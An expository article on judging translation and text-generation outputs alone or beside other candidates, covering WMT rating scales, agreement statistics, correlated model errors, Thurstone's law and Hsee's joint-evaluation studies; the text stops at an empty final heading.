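# Judging One Output by Comparing It with Others in Automatic Evaluation

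## Judging an output alone and judging it beside others

Automatic evaluation is the use of a program to estimate the quality of another program's output. Developers of translation systems, summarisers and chatbots rely on it because human raters are too slow and expensive to reread thousands of outputs every time a system changes. Since 2007 the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly competition in which teams submit programs that score translations, and the organisers compare those scores with human raters' scores. Much of the field's vocabulary and public data comes from WMT.

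*PEAR* (2026), which introduces a translation metric of the same name, describes nearly all translation metrics as scoring one translation at a time. Each takes the source text, one translation and sometimes a trusted human translation, and returns a single number. The alternative is to give the program several outputs for the same input, so that it can rate each one by comparing it with the others.

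### The task, with an example

Let s be an input, such as a sentence to translate, and let t be a candidate, one output for that input. A human rater gives t a score y, and the judge predicts y. The judge may be a trained metric (a neural network that learned from past human scores), a reward model (a network that learned from human preferences and supplies the training signal for other models), or a language model prompted for a rating. Human raters are judges too, and they disagree with one another.

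In pointwise scoring, the judge computes f(s, t). In comparative scoring, it computes f(s, t, 𝒞), where 𝒞 is a set of context candidates (other outputs for the same s). Unlike the pointwise score, the comparative score of t can change when the members of 𝒞 change, even if s and t stay the same. This effect is called pool dependence.

In an invented example, three systems translate the Italian sentence "Il permesso costa 450 euro e vale 90 giorni," and a human rater scores each translation out of 100.

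| Candidate | Translation | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The permit costs 450 euros and is valid for 90 days. | 95 |
| B | The permit costs 540 euros and lasts 90 days. | 40 |
| C | The permit costs 450 euros and is worth 90 days. | 65 |

B gets the price wrong. C takes the verb "vale" in its other sense, "is worth", which gives an odd sentence that a patient reader could still understand.

### Four kinds of answer

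People use "comparison" for several different things a judge might do. A judge that agreed perfectly with the human rater would handle the permit sentence as follows.

| Kind of judgement | What the judge receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute score in isolation | The source and C | 65 |
| Absolute score with others in view | The source and C, with A and B as context | 65 |
| Graded difference | The source, A and C | A is better by 30 |
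| Bare preference | The source, A and C | A |

Both absolute scores have the same target, but they rest on different evidence. A judge that scores C alone has to work out from the Italian how much damage "is worth 90 days" does, while a judge that sees A can also compare the phrase with A's "is valid for 90 days". In joint scoring, the judge receives A, B and C together and returns a score for each.

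Automatic judges can score one output alone, grade the difference between two outputs, or only pick the better one. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) scores translations with a language-model judge that lists the errors in one translation and returns a number from 0 to 100. The PEAR metric compares two translations and returns which is better and by how much. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) gives a prompt that asks a language model to pick the more accurate of two translations, labelled A and B, and to ignore the labels.

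Scores carry more information than differences or preferences. Scores of 95 and 65 give a difference of 30, and the sign of the difference gives the preference. But a difference of 30 does not determine the scores, which could also be 40 and 10. A preference for one translation over another would be the same whether the worse one was poor or nearly perfect. So a judge that returns only preferences can pick the best translation from a list, but it cannot show whether that translation is good enough to publish.

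### Context candidates, references and scored examples

A reference is a trusted translation, traditionally written by a professional, against which the judge checks t. Scoring without a reference is called quality estimation. Context candidates, unlike references, may contain errors. B can serve as a context candidate for A even though B's price is wrong, but a judge that treated B as a reference would penalize A for having the right price.

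The distinction between judging an output alone and judging it beside others has become less clear. WMT (2026) told entrants that any references for that year's test would be machine translations that human editors had corrected or an automatic process had selected and reviewed. Such a reference could retain an error that several systems share.

A judge may also receive scored examples of other inputs. In an invented example, the sentence "Il biglietto costa 12 euro" is translated as "The ticket costs 21 euros" and has a human score of 35. This is evidence of how harshly raters treat a wrong price, but it contains nothing about the permit. In *COMET-poly*, Züfle, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) build one metric that receives other translations of the same source and a separate one that receives scored examples.

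### Where the human scores come from

The earliest WMT labels were comparisons. According to *FiRE* (2026), raters between 2008 and 2016 ranked five translations of each sentence from best to worst, with a reference available. Absolute scales then replaced these rankings, and three of them supply most of the labels used to train judges.

In Direct Assessment (DA), a rater moves a slider between 0 and 100 to show how adequately a translation conveys the source or the reference. Raters use different parts of the scale, so WMT standardised each rater's scores before averaging them (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020, *Tangled up in BLEU*).

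In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert marks each stretch of text that contains an error and records the error's category and severity. A formula then computes the score from these marks, so the expert doesn't give an overall number. In the version that WMT (2025) published, a translation starts at 0 and loses 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error, and 0.1 for each minor punctuation error. An untranslated text gets a fixed −25, so a translation with six major errors, at −30, scores lower than no translation.

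In Error Span Annotation (ESA), raters mark error spans and their severities, but not their categories, and then give a direct assessment (DA) score (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026, *Pearmut*). The scoring slider is labelled broken at 0%, flawed at 33%, good at 66% and perfect at 100% (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). Fourteen of the sixteen language pairs in the 2025 competition had ESA labels. In 2026, WMT kept the 0–100 range but had raters score three translations on one screen, following a protocol from *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026). The newest labels are therefore absolute scores given by raters who could see other translations.

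The choice of scale affects how far apart the scores are. Suppose an MQM expert marks the price in B as a major error and "is worth" in C as a minor one. The MQM scores are then 0 for A, −5 for B and −1 for C. Züfle and colleagues convert such labels to the DA range with 1 − (5 × major + minor)/100, which gives 1.00, 0.95 and 0.99. The slider scores on the same range were 0.95, 0.40 and 0.65. The order is the same, but the gap between A and B is 0.05 instead of 0.55.

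Raters also differ from one another, even when they use the same scale. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators each score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for a translation averaged 15.57 points.

### How to test a judge

Testing a judge means measuring how well its scores x agree with the human scores y. Four statistics do most of the work.

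Pearson correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the means. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and adding a constant to every judge score does not change it.

Kendall's tau-b depends only on the order of the candidates. It equals (P − Q) / √((N − Tₓ)(N − Tᵧ)), where N is the number of candidate pairs, P and Q are the numbers of pairs that the judge and the human put in the same order and in opposite orders, and Tₓ and Tᵧ are the numbers of pairs tied in the judge's and the human's scores. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same candidate as the human. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between x and y in points, so it is the only one of the four that penalizes a judge for using the scale differently from the raters.

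Two invented judges show how these can differ on the permit sentence. One overlooks the swapped digits in B. The other judges everything correctly but then takes 20 points off every score.

| | A | B | C | Pearson | Tau-b | Pairwise accuracy | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 95 | 40 | 65 | | | | |
| Digit-blind judge | 90 | 85 | 70 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 18.3 |
| Harsh judge | 75 | 20 | 45 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20.0 |

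The digit-blind judge has a slightly better MAE than the harsh judge, although it ranks the translation with the wrong price above C. The harsh judge is perfect on the other three measures.

Pearson correlation is known to be sensitive to outliers. Mathur and colleagues compared metric scores with human scores for the 22 English–German systems in the 2019 competition. One metric, YiSi-2, had a correlation of 0.92 across all the systems, but −0.01 without the two whose human scores lay far from the rest. The high correlation came from separating very bad systems from the others, and the metric was no help in judging the remaining 20.

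Partly for this reason, evaluators comparing whole systems moved towards pairwise accuracy, the fraction of system pairs that the judge ranks in the same order as humans do. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (2026) also describes soft pairwise accuracy, a refinement that takes statistical significance into account, so that swapping two systems of nearly equal quality lowers the score only slightly. Pairwise accuracy also works for translations of a single sentence. The Hunyuan team's 651 translations are three for each of 217 sources, which gives three pairs per source. Their judge chose the same winner as the gold standard in 59.91% of the pairs, and the ten annotators averaged 54.7%, even though the gold standard came from expert revisions of the annotators' own scores. Random guessing would get about half of the untied pairs right. Translations of similar quality are hard for both people and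 automatic judges to tell apart.

### Agreement across inputs and agreement within one

All four statistics can be computed globally or within each input, and the two methods can give completely different results. Global agreement pools every candidate for every input. Within-input agreement compares only candidates for the same input, then averages or otherwise combines the results across inputs.

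The example now has a second invented input, a line of dialect that all three systems translate badly, and two more judges. The source-only judge estimates from the source alone how hard the sentence is to translate, so it gives every candidate the same score. The ordering judge ranks the candidates for each input correctly, but its output doesn't indicate which input is harder.

| Input | Candidate | Human | Source-only judge | Ordering judge |
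|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | A | 95 | 70 | 45 |
| Permit | B | 40 | 70 | 25 |
| Permit | C | 65 | 70 | 35 |
| Dialect | A | 15 | 10 | 80 |
| Dialect | B | 10 | 10 | 70 |
| Dialect | C | 5 | 10 | 60 |
| **Global Pearson** | | | 0.87 | −0.62 |
| **Within-input pairs in the right order** | | | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

A global correlation of 0.87 would look excellent in a results table, and the judge that earned it cannot separate any two translations of one sentence. (Its within-input Pearson correlation is strictly undefined, since its scores do not vary, and the usual convention is to record 0.)

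DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, explain the 0.87 by proving that the Pearson correlation of a set of scores equals the Pearson correlation of the differences between all pairs of those scores. Six scores make fifteen pairs, and nine of those pairs compare a translation of the permit sentence with a translation of the dialect line. The source-only judge's correlation comes entirely from those nine pairs.

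This also happens with real metrics. The 2024 competition included "sentinel" metrics, which their designers deliberately give too little information in order to expose weak tests. One of them received only the source text. For English–German, DiIanni and Deutsch report that it had a global Pearson correlation of 0.262, ranking 13th among 26 metrics. It ranked ahead of COMETKiwi (0.229), a trained metric that does receive the translation, and BLEU (0.149), which counts word sequences shared with a reference. The sentinel metric's within-input correlation was 0.000.

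Knowing that a sentence is hard helps an agency decide which translations to send to a human editor, because that decision needs scores that are comparable across inputs. A judge that only orders translations of the same sentence would be very poor for this purpose. Only within-input agreement matters when choosing the best of several translations of one sentence.

A correlation computed separately for each input can be unreliable because each input has few candidates. If all the translations of a sentence are perfect except one with a trivial slip, that translation becomes an extreme outlier in the sentence's correlation. To address this, DiIanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which pools the score differences between candidates for the same input over all inputs and computes one Pearson correlation on them. On the six invented scores, PDP is 0 for the source-only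 judge and 0.82 for the ordering judge. The ordering judge's PDP is below 1 because it scores A 20 points above B on the permit sentence and 20 points above C on the dialect line, while the human gaps are 55 and 10.

WMT has favoured the within-input view. Its main measure for single segments in 2025 was a form of pairwise accuracy that credits correctly predicted ties and only pairs translations of the same source. In 2026, the Hunyuan team report, it was a version of PDP. Elsewhere, tau-b can reflect either view, depending on whether it is grouped by input. IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track*, part of a conference on spoken language translation, groups it by input to measure how well a metric selects the best translation of a single source. Züfle and colleagues compute tau-b, Pearson correlation and MAE without grouping. An extra candidate could therefore raise their figures by helping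 the metric order translations or merely by revealing that a source is difficult, and the pooled figures don't show which.

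## Why other candidates carry information about the one being judged

A simple objection to showing a judge other candidates is that translation C of the permit sentence would be exactly as good if nobody had written A or B. The human score is y = q(s, t), which depends on the source s and the translation t but not on the candidate set 𝒞. A judge that has s and t therefore has everything that determines the score. If its score for C changes when it also sees A, at least one of the two scores must be wrong.

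That last step is correct, but a judge that was wrong at first may be less wrong after seeing other candidates. The objection would make other candidates useless only if the judge could work out q from s and t without error and the human score depended only on s and t, and neither is true.

### Having the source is not the same as understanding it

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that decrypting a message increases the information a limited reader can use, even though it adds none in the classical sense, which assumes a reader with unlimited computing power. Another translation similarly helps a judge with weak Italian. A's "is valid for 90 days" is evidence about what "vale" means, and the difference between the price of 450 in A and 540 in B shows that at least one is wrong.

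Real metrics can miss obvious errors. Züfle and colleagues describe a Czech translation that changes "1/3" in the English source to "2/3". A human rater scored it 0.5 out of 100, but their baseline metric, which received only the source and the translation, gave it 85.2. The version that also received another translation of the source gave it 2.79. They chose this example from the cases where the extra translation helped most, so it doesn't show how often such large corrections occur.

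### Raters' scores depend on what else they saw

Human raters do not score each output independently of the others they see. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) studied Spanish–English translations that at least fifteen crowd workers had rated in the same fixed order. Translations that came straight after a low-scoring item scored on average 0.18 standard deviations lower than those that came after a high-scoring one. Averaging the fifteen or more workers' scores only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen the items in the same order. Random ordering removes most of this bias from a system's average score, but the individual translation scores that developers use to train metrics stay biased.

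The preceding items in that study were generally translations of other sentences, and the next score shifted towards theirs. Rival translations on the same screen seem to have the opposite effect. Zouhar and colleagues, who draw on Christopher Hsee's work on joint and separate evaluation, found that a translation scored about half a point lower when shown beside a stronger one.

If the raters saw the context candidates, those candidates help predict the human score even for a judge that understands the source perfectly. Some of this gain is suspect, because a judge that takes half a point off a translation when a better one is shown with it will agree more closely with the raters without knowing anything more about the translation.

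### Why extra input cannot hurt an ideal judge

Suppose the judge wants the smallest possible average squared error. Let Y be the human score, X whatever the judge can extract from s and t, and Z whatever it can extract from the other candidates. The best prediction from X alone is E[Y | X], the average score of all the cases that look the same to the judge. Its expected squared error is the variance Var(Y | X). The law of total variance splits this into two parts:

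Var(Y | X) = E[ Var(Y | X, Z) | X ] + Var( E[Y | X, Z] | X )

The left-hand side is the error without the other candidates, and the first term on the right is the average error with them. The last term is a variance that measures how much the ideal prediction changes with Z, so it cannot be negative. Seeing the other candidates therefore lowers the ideal judge's expected error by exactly that amount, and the error stays the same only if they never change the prediction.

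This holds only on average. In a single case the extra input can make the prediction worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* makes the same point about usable information, which can be negative for one item although the average is not.

No real judge is ideal, but a similar guarantee holds for limited judges. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) considers a predictor that can only use models from a restricted family, and requires that the family allow side information to be ignored. The best model in such a family therefore cannot do worse with the side information than without it.

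If other candidates make a judge worse on average, then, the cause has to be one of the following:

- **Limited training.** The judge learned to use the other candidates from too little data, or from the wrong kind. When Züfle and colleagues trained on WMT scores and tested on biomedical translations, the Pearson correlation was 0.100 for the baseline and 0.029 for the metric that read other translations. After further training on biomedical scores the order reversed, with 0.139 for the baseline and 0.215 for the other metric. A third version, trained from scratch on both kinds of data, was again worse with the other translations (0.081 against 0.165), so biomedical data alone did not reliably cure the problem.
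- **Distraction.** The judge could in principle ignore the extra text but doesn't. Züfle and colleagues also prompted a general language model with 70 billion parameters, and its correlation fell slightly, from 0.266 to 0.245, when the prompt included the most similar other translation.
- **A change in what the score means.** The human scores for the dialect line were 15, 10 and 5. A judge that reads the three translations together and spreads them over the whole scale might return 90, 50 and 10. It has the order right, but it is now reporting relative standing, and the guarantee only covers a judge that is still trying to predict Y.

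### A worked example

An invented example shows how much another candidate can help a judge. A translation is fine except possibly for one number, and it scores 90 if the number is right and 30 if it is wrong. The judge cannot determine from the source whether the number is right, but it puts the probability at 0.8.

Without other information, the best prediction is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78. The two possible scores are 60 points apart, so the error variance is 60² × 0.8 × 0.2 = 576.

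Now the judge sees a second candidate from an independent system, whose number is also right with probability 0.8. All the judge can do is check whether the two numbers match. Suppose that two wrong numbers never match. There are then two cases:

- The numbers match, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Both must be right, so the judge predicts 90 and makes no error.
- The numbers differ, with probability 0.36. The translation being judged is the right one in 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 of all cases, so its chance of being right is 0.16/0.36 = 4/9. The best prediction is 30 + 60 × 4/9 = 56.7, and the error variance is 3600 × 4/9 × 5/9 = 889.

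The average error variance is 0.64 × 0 + 0.36 × 889 = 320. The drop equals the variance of the prediction, consistent with the formula: 0.64 × (90 − 78)² + 0.36 × (56.7 − 78)² = 256.

The prediction still gets worse in the 16% of cases where the translation is right and the other candidate is wrong. In these cases the judge predicts 56.7 for a translation that deserves 90, so its error grows from 12 points to 33.

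Independent systems can also make the same mistake. If two wrong numbers always match, the numbers match with probability 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and matching numbers are right only 0.64/0.68 = 94% of the time. The variance after a match is 3600 × 0.941 × 0.059 = 199. The numbers differ with probability 0.32, and since either is equally likely to be right, the variance is then 3600 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 900. The average variance is 0.68 × 199 + 0.32 × 900 ≈ 424.

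If the second candidate is an exact copy of the first, the numbers always match, so the match adds no information. The prediction stays at 78 and the variance at 576.

When the two numbers differ, the judge has no reason to prefer either, so it gives both candidates the same score of 56.7. The second candidate has improved the absolute scores without helping the judge order the two translations. To order them, the judge needs evidence that favors one, such as a third candidate that agrees with one of them or a closer check of the number in the source. With two other independent candidates, the variance falls to about 80 if wrong numbers never match, but only to about 305 if they always do.

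### Candidates that make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often real models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. These rates fall between the two extremes in the worked example.

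| Second candidate | Numbers match | Prediction if they match | Prediction if they differ | Average error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 576 |
| Independent, wrong numbers never match | 64.0% | 90 | 56.7 | 320 |
| Independent, wrong numbers match 42% of the time | 65.7% | 88.5 | 58.0 | 366 |
| Independent, wrong numbers match 60% of the time | 66.4% | 87.8 | 58.6 | 385 |
| Independent, wrong numbers always match | 68.0% | 86.5 | 60 | 424 |
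| Exact copy | 100% | 78 | | 576 |

There are more ways to get a number wrong in a translation than to choose a wrong option in a quiz, so translation systems may agree on their mistakes less often than models answering a quiz. However, Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models share more of their errors, even when their companies and architectures differ, so the candidates people most want to compare today are probably less independent than those of a few years ago.

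The rows for independent candidates also assume that one system's failure says nothing about whether the other fails. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the general case. If two models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

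When 15 open-weight models judged whether claims were true, their errors had an average correlation of about 0.25. With error rates p₁ = p₂ = 0.2, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the chance that both are wrong, from 4% to 8%. If wrong numbers always match, this raises the error variance in the worked example from 424 to 474.

Taking the second candidate from a different developer may do little to reduce shared errors. In one test based on the models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly.

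Another answer sampled from the same model is closer to an exact copy than to independent evidence. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which models answered each question fifty times. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model from 2025) gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples on about three quarters of the questions. These repeated answers were wrong 48% of the time.

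This matters for any method that treats agreement as a sign of quality, including minimum Bayes risk decoding, which keeps the candidate most similar to the rest. Adding more candidates does not necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

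### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

The worked example was about one candidate's absolute score. When a judge only has to rank two candidates, errors that affect both equally don't change the ranking. The standard account of this is nearly a century old.

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered a person who repeatedly compares two specimens, such as two samples of handwriting. The person's impression of each specimen varies from one occasion to the next, around a typical value S and with standard deviation σ. On each occasion, the person picks whichever specimen makes the better impression. The difference between the two impressions then has standard deviation √(σₐ² + σᵦ² − 2ρσₐσᵦ), where ρ is the correlation between the two deviations in the same judgement. The chance of preferring a to b is

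P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (Sₐ − Sᵦ) / √(σₐ² + σᵦ² − 2ρσₐσᵦ) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a true gap of 5 points, with both standard deviations equal to 10, the correlation makes a large difference.

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the correct order |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17.3 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 14.1 | 0.64 |
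| 0.8 | 6.3 | 0.79 |

Thurstone explained why the correlation ρ could be positive or negative. A rater in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes ρ positive. Contrast makes ρ negative, because an unusually good impression of one specimen lowers the impression of the other. He thought contrast was slight for complex things like handwriting, and his simplified versions of the law set ρ to zero.

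An automatic judge that misreads an input errs much as a human judge in a generous mood does. If it mistakes a hard sentence for an easy one, it will overrate every translation of that sentence. The judge's score for a can be written as Sₐ + h + dₐ, where h is the error common to all candidates for the input and dₐ is the error specific to a. With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 10, the total error variance of 100 consists of 80 from h and 20 from dₐ. Subtracting b's score from a's removes h and leaves an error variance of 20 + 20 = 40, or a standard deviation of about 6.3.

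The judge does not need to see both candidates for that calculation. A pointwise judge can score a and b separately, and subtracting the scores still cancels the shared error. To show that seeing the candidates together helps, an evaluation has to find a gain over this subtraction.

Cancellation also does not reduce the error in the absolute score, whose variance is still 100. Averaging the scores of ten candidates for the same input would not remove h either. The mean would still estimate the candidates' average quality with an error variance of 80 + 20/10 = 82. The *PEAR* metric has the same limit by design. Its network computes an internal number for each of the two translations, but these are not quality scores, because the network is trained only on their difference and adding 50 to both would change nothing.

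### Whether direct comparison beats subtraction

An objection similar to the opening one is that comparing two items directly can never beat scoring each one and subtracting, because anyone with two scores can put them in order and processing data cannot create information. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this on people in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They gave each of seven tasks, five of which had known answers, to 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Some workers estimated a number for every item, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger one. Shah and colleagues then converted the first group's numbers into orderings.

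| Task | Wrong orders, direct comparison | Wrong orders, separate estimates | Median time, comparison | Median time, estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Counts of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

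Each person's estimates were compared with that person's other estimates, which cancelled any constant tendency to guess high or low. Direct comparison still did better on every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by scoring each and then subtracting. The data-processing argument assumes that they do. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes this as the assumption that scores and comparisons suffer from the same type of statistical fluctuation.

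A single comparison still carries less information than a score. In Shah and colleagues' theoretical model, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as judgements are added, so comparison is better only if its noise is low enough.

Those experiments were on people, but *PEAR* has a similar result for a trained metric. Its developers compared it with metrics that score one translation at a time, built on the same network and trained on the same data, so that one translation's score could be subtracted from the other's. PEAR, which reads both translations together, agreed better with human raters, so reading them together did more than cancel shared error.

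### Three routes to a better judgement

Other candidates can therefore help in three ways, and it matters which one is at work, because they improve different things.

**Error detection** is how another candidate helps in the "1/3" example. The other candidate differs from t where t is wrong, and the difference exposes the error. This can improve both the absolute score and the order if the judge can tell which side of the difference is wrong. The other candidate does not have to be good. For translations that human raters had scored below the median, Züfle and colleagues found that the Pearson correlation rose from 0.188 to 0.260 when the metric's input also included the best of the other translations, and to 0.275 when it included the worst. A bad translation usually has different errors, so it can still expose the errors in t. It does need to differ from t, and Züfle and colleagues excluded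 exact copies in training. Among different translations, those similar to t worked slightly better than random ones, with a tau-b of 0.127 against 0.118 (and 0.079 with none), perhaps because they have fewer harmless differences from t.

**Scale calibration** helps a judge that has found the error but does not know how many points to deduct. In the permit example, the judge might deduct 10 points or 50 for "is worth 90 days". Seeing one translation with no errors and another with the wrong price suggests a score between theirs. This mostly improves the accuracy of the gaps between scores, not their order. It is also the route most vulnerable to pool dependence, because a pool of poor translations can make a mediocre one look excellent.

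**Cancellation of input difficulty** removes the error h that all candidates for an input share. It improves only within-input agreement, and subtracting pointwise scores already achieves it. Reading the candidates together adds to this benefit only if it makes the judge's errors on them more alike, for example because the judge applies one reading of an ambiguous source to every candidate.

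## What happens when human raters see several outputs at once

Psychologists and translation researchers have tested how people's judgements change when they see several things together instead of one at a time. The psychological findings suggest which judgements should change, and researchers running translation campaigns have tried several ways of showing raters alternatives.

### Some qualities are hard to judge alone

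Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries, but among students who saw only one, those who saw the undamaged dictionary offered more.

Hsee's explanation is that a torn cover looks bad to anyone, but most students don't know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. According to the evaluability hypothesis, an attribute that is hard to evaluate on its own, like the number of entries, influences people less when they judge an option alone than when they see it beside another. An attribute that is easy to evaluate, like the condition of the cover, influences them more when they judge the option alone.

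Seeing an alternative seems to help by showing raters what values are possible. In another experiment, 202 students priced CD changers. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. All the students knew that lower distortion meant better sound. Those who saw both would pay more for the 5-disc model, which had the better sound. When each student saw only one, students would pay more for the 20-disc model. Hsee then told other students that distortion ranges from 0.002% to 0.012% on most models, and those who saw a single CD changer also paid more for the better sound. So a rater who already knows the range of quality has less to gain from seeing alternatives.

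None of these prices is right or wrong, but Hsee (1998) found a case where judging one option alone leads to a clear mistake. People who saw only one dinner set rated a set of 24 intact pieces above a set with those 24 pieces plus seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies with reversals between joint and separate evaluation and explained them in the same way.

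A rater can notice clumsy wording in a translation without seeing any others, but a missing detail is easier to overlook until another translation includes it. If the evaluability hypothesis carries over to translation, raters who see translations side by side should give more weight to accuracy.

### Ranking five translations at a time

Before ranking became WMT's standard method, raters scored translations on two five-point scales, one for fluency and one for adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's meaning the translation keeps. Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues (2007), in *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation*, compared these scales with two ranking tasks. Raters ordered translations of a whole sentence from best to worst in one task and translations of a highlighted phrase in the other. More than 100 people spent 330 hours on the judgements.

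The measure of agreement was kappa, (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is how often two judgements agree and P(E) is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance.

| Task | Kappa between raters | Kappa when a rater repeats a judgement | Average time per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency scale | 0.25 | 0.54 | 26 s for both scales |
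| Adequacy scale | 0.23 | 0.47 | |
| Ranking sentences | 0.37 | 0.62 | 20 s |
| Ranking phrases | 0.54 | 0.74 | 11 s |

Ranking was faster and more consistent than rating on the two scales. But the experiment doesn't show what raters gain from seeing alternatives, because every task showed up to five translations at once and only the form of the answer differed. Callison-Burch and colleagues also noticed that many raters were already using the scales to rank. When the researchers converted the scale ratings into orderings, the kappas between raters rose only to 0.28 and 0.31.

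WMT adopted ranking, with ties allowed, and each block of five translations gave ten pairwise comparisons. A system's official score was the share of its comparisons that it won or tied. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) re-examined the 2010 data, mainly for English–Czech, and found several problems.

The official score counted ties as wins. By that measure, CU-Bojar, Bojar's own entry, scored 65.6% and a commercial system called PC-Trans scored 62.1%, although PC-Trans won more comparisons outright (49.4% against 45.0%). CU-Bojar tied more often because it resembled other entries more closely. Bojar and colleagues proposed ignoring ties and dividing wins by wins plus losses, which gives both systems just under 57%.

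A system's score also depended on which competitors it was compared with. A third entry, CU-Tecto, beat CU-Bojar by 45.7% to 35.8% in the 81 blocks that contained both, yet its official score was 60.1% to CU-Bojar's 65.6%. Bojar and colleagues could not tell whether CU-Tecto had been unlucky in its other blocks or whether 81 blocks were too few. The organisers also included the reference translation as a competitor, to catch careless raters. It won or tied about 96% of its comparisons, so being compared with it often could lower a system's score. In English–German, systems compared with it more often tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.43), but over all eight language directions the correlation was only −0.11.

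The rankings were noisy as well. Agreement between raters was reasonable only for sentences of up to about ten words, and the median sentence had twenty. Two systems once produced the same Czech sentence, and a rater who ranked the outputs twice gave the two copies ranks 2 and 5 the first time and 5 and 4 the second.

Reducing the block to two translations did not solve this. The main developers of CU-Bojar and CU-Tecto compared their systems on 63 sentences without knowing which translation was whose. They gave the same verdict on 56% of them, and each slightly preferred his own system. Much of their disagreement came from 15 sentences where one picked a winner and the other rejected both translations as wrong. On these sentences they disagreed about how good a translation has to be, which a preference alone does not record. When four more people judged the same 63 sentences, all six agreed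 on only 24%.

Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2012) also found low consistency in pairwise judgements, even when the same rater saw the same pair twice. They later developed Direct Assessment, which shows raters one translation at a time, and WMT began using it in 2016. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) report that Direct Assessment needed fifteen or more judgements of each translation to be reliable and that, as systems improved, it wrongly ranked good human translations below machine output. WMT then brought in expert error marking with MQM in 2021.

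### Keeping the numbers and the alternatives

Ranking shows raters the alternatives but discards the size of the differences between them, while Direct Assessment records the size without showing the alternatives. In 2018 two groups proposed methods that do both. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) builds on magnitude estimation, in which a rater gives each output a number relative to a fixed reference sentence. *RankME* also shows raters several outputs together and has them score the outputs relative to one another. They report that this made ratings significantly more reliable and consistent than those from traditional methods.

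*Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a competition among 21 systems that turned structured data into sentences. Crowd workers saw five randomly chosen outputs for the same data and rated them with RankME. They rated quality with the data in view and naturalness without it, in separate sessions to keep one rating from influencing the other. Callison-Burch and colleagues had suspected this problem with ratings of fluency and adequacy.

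Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, compared Direct Assessment, pairwise ranking and a hybrid called EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels), which also has raters score items shown together. EASL's scores correlated better with the known correct values and took raters much less time. Both RankME and EASL use a statistical model to turn ratings into a ranking of systems, which makes the result harder to interpret than a plain average.

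### Marking errors side by side

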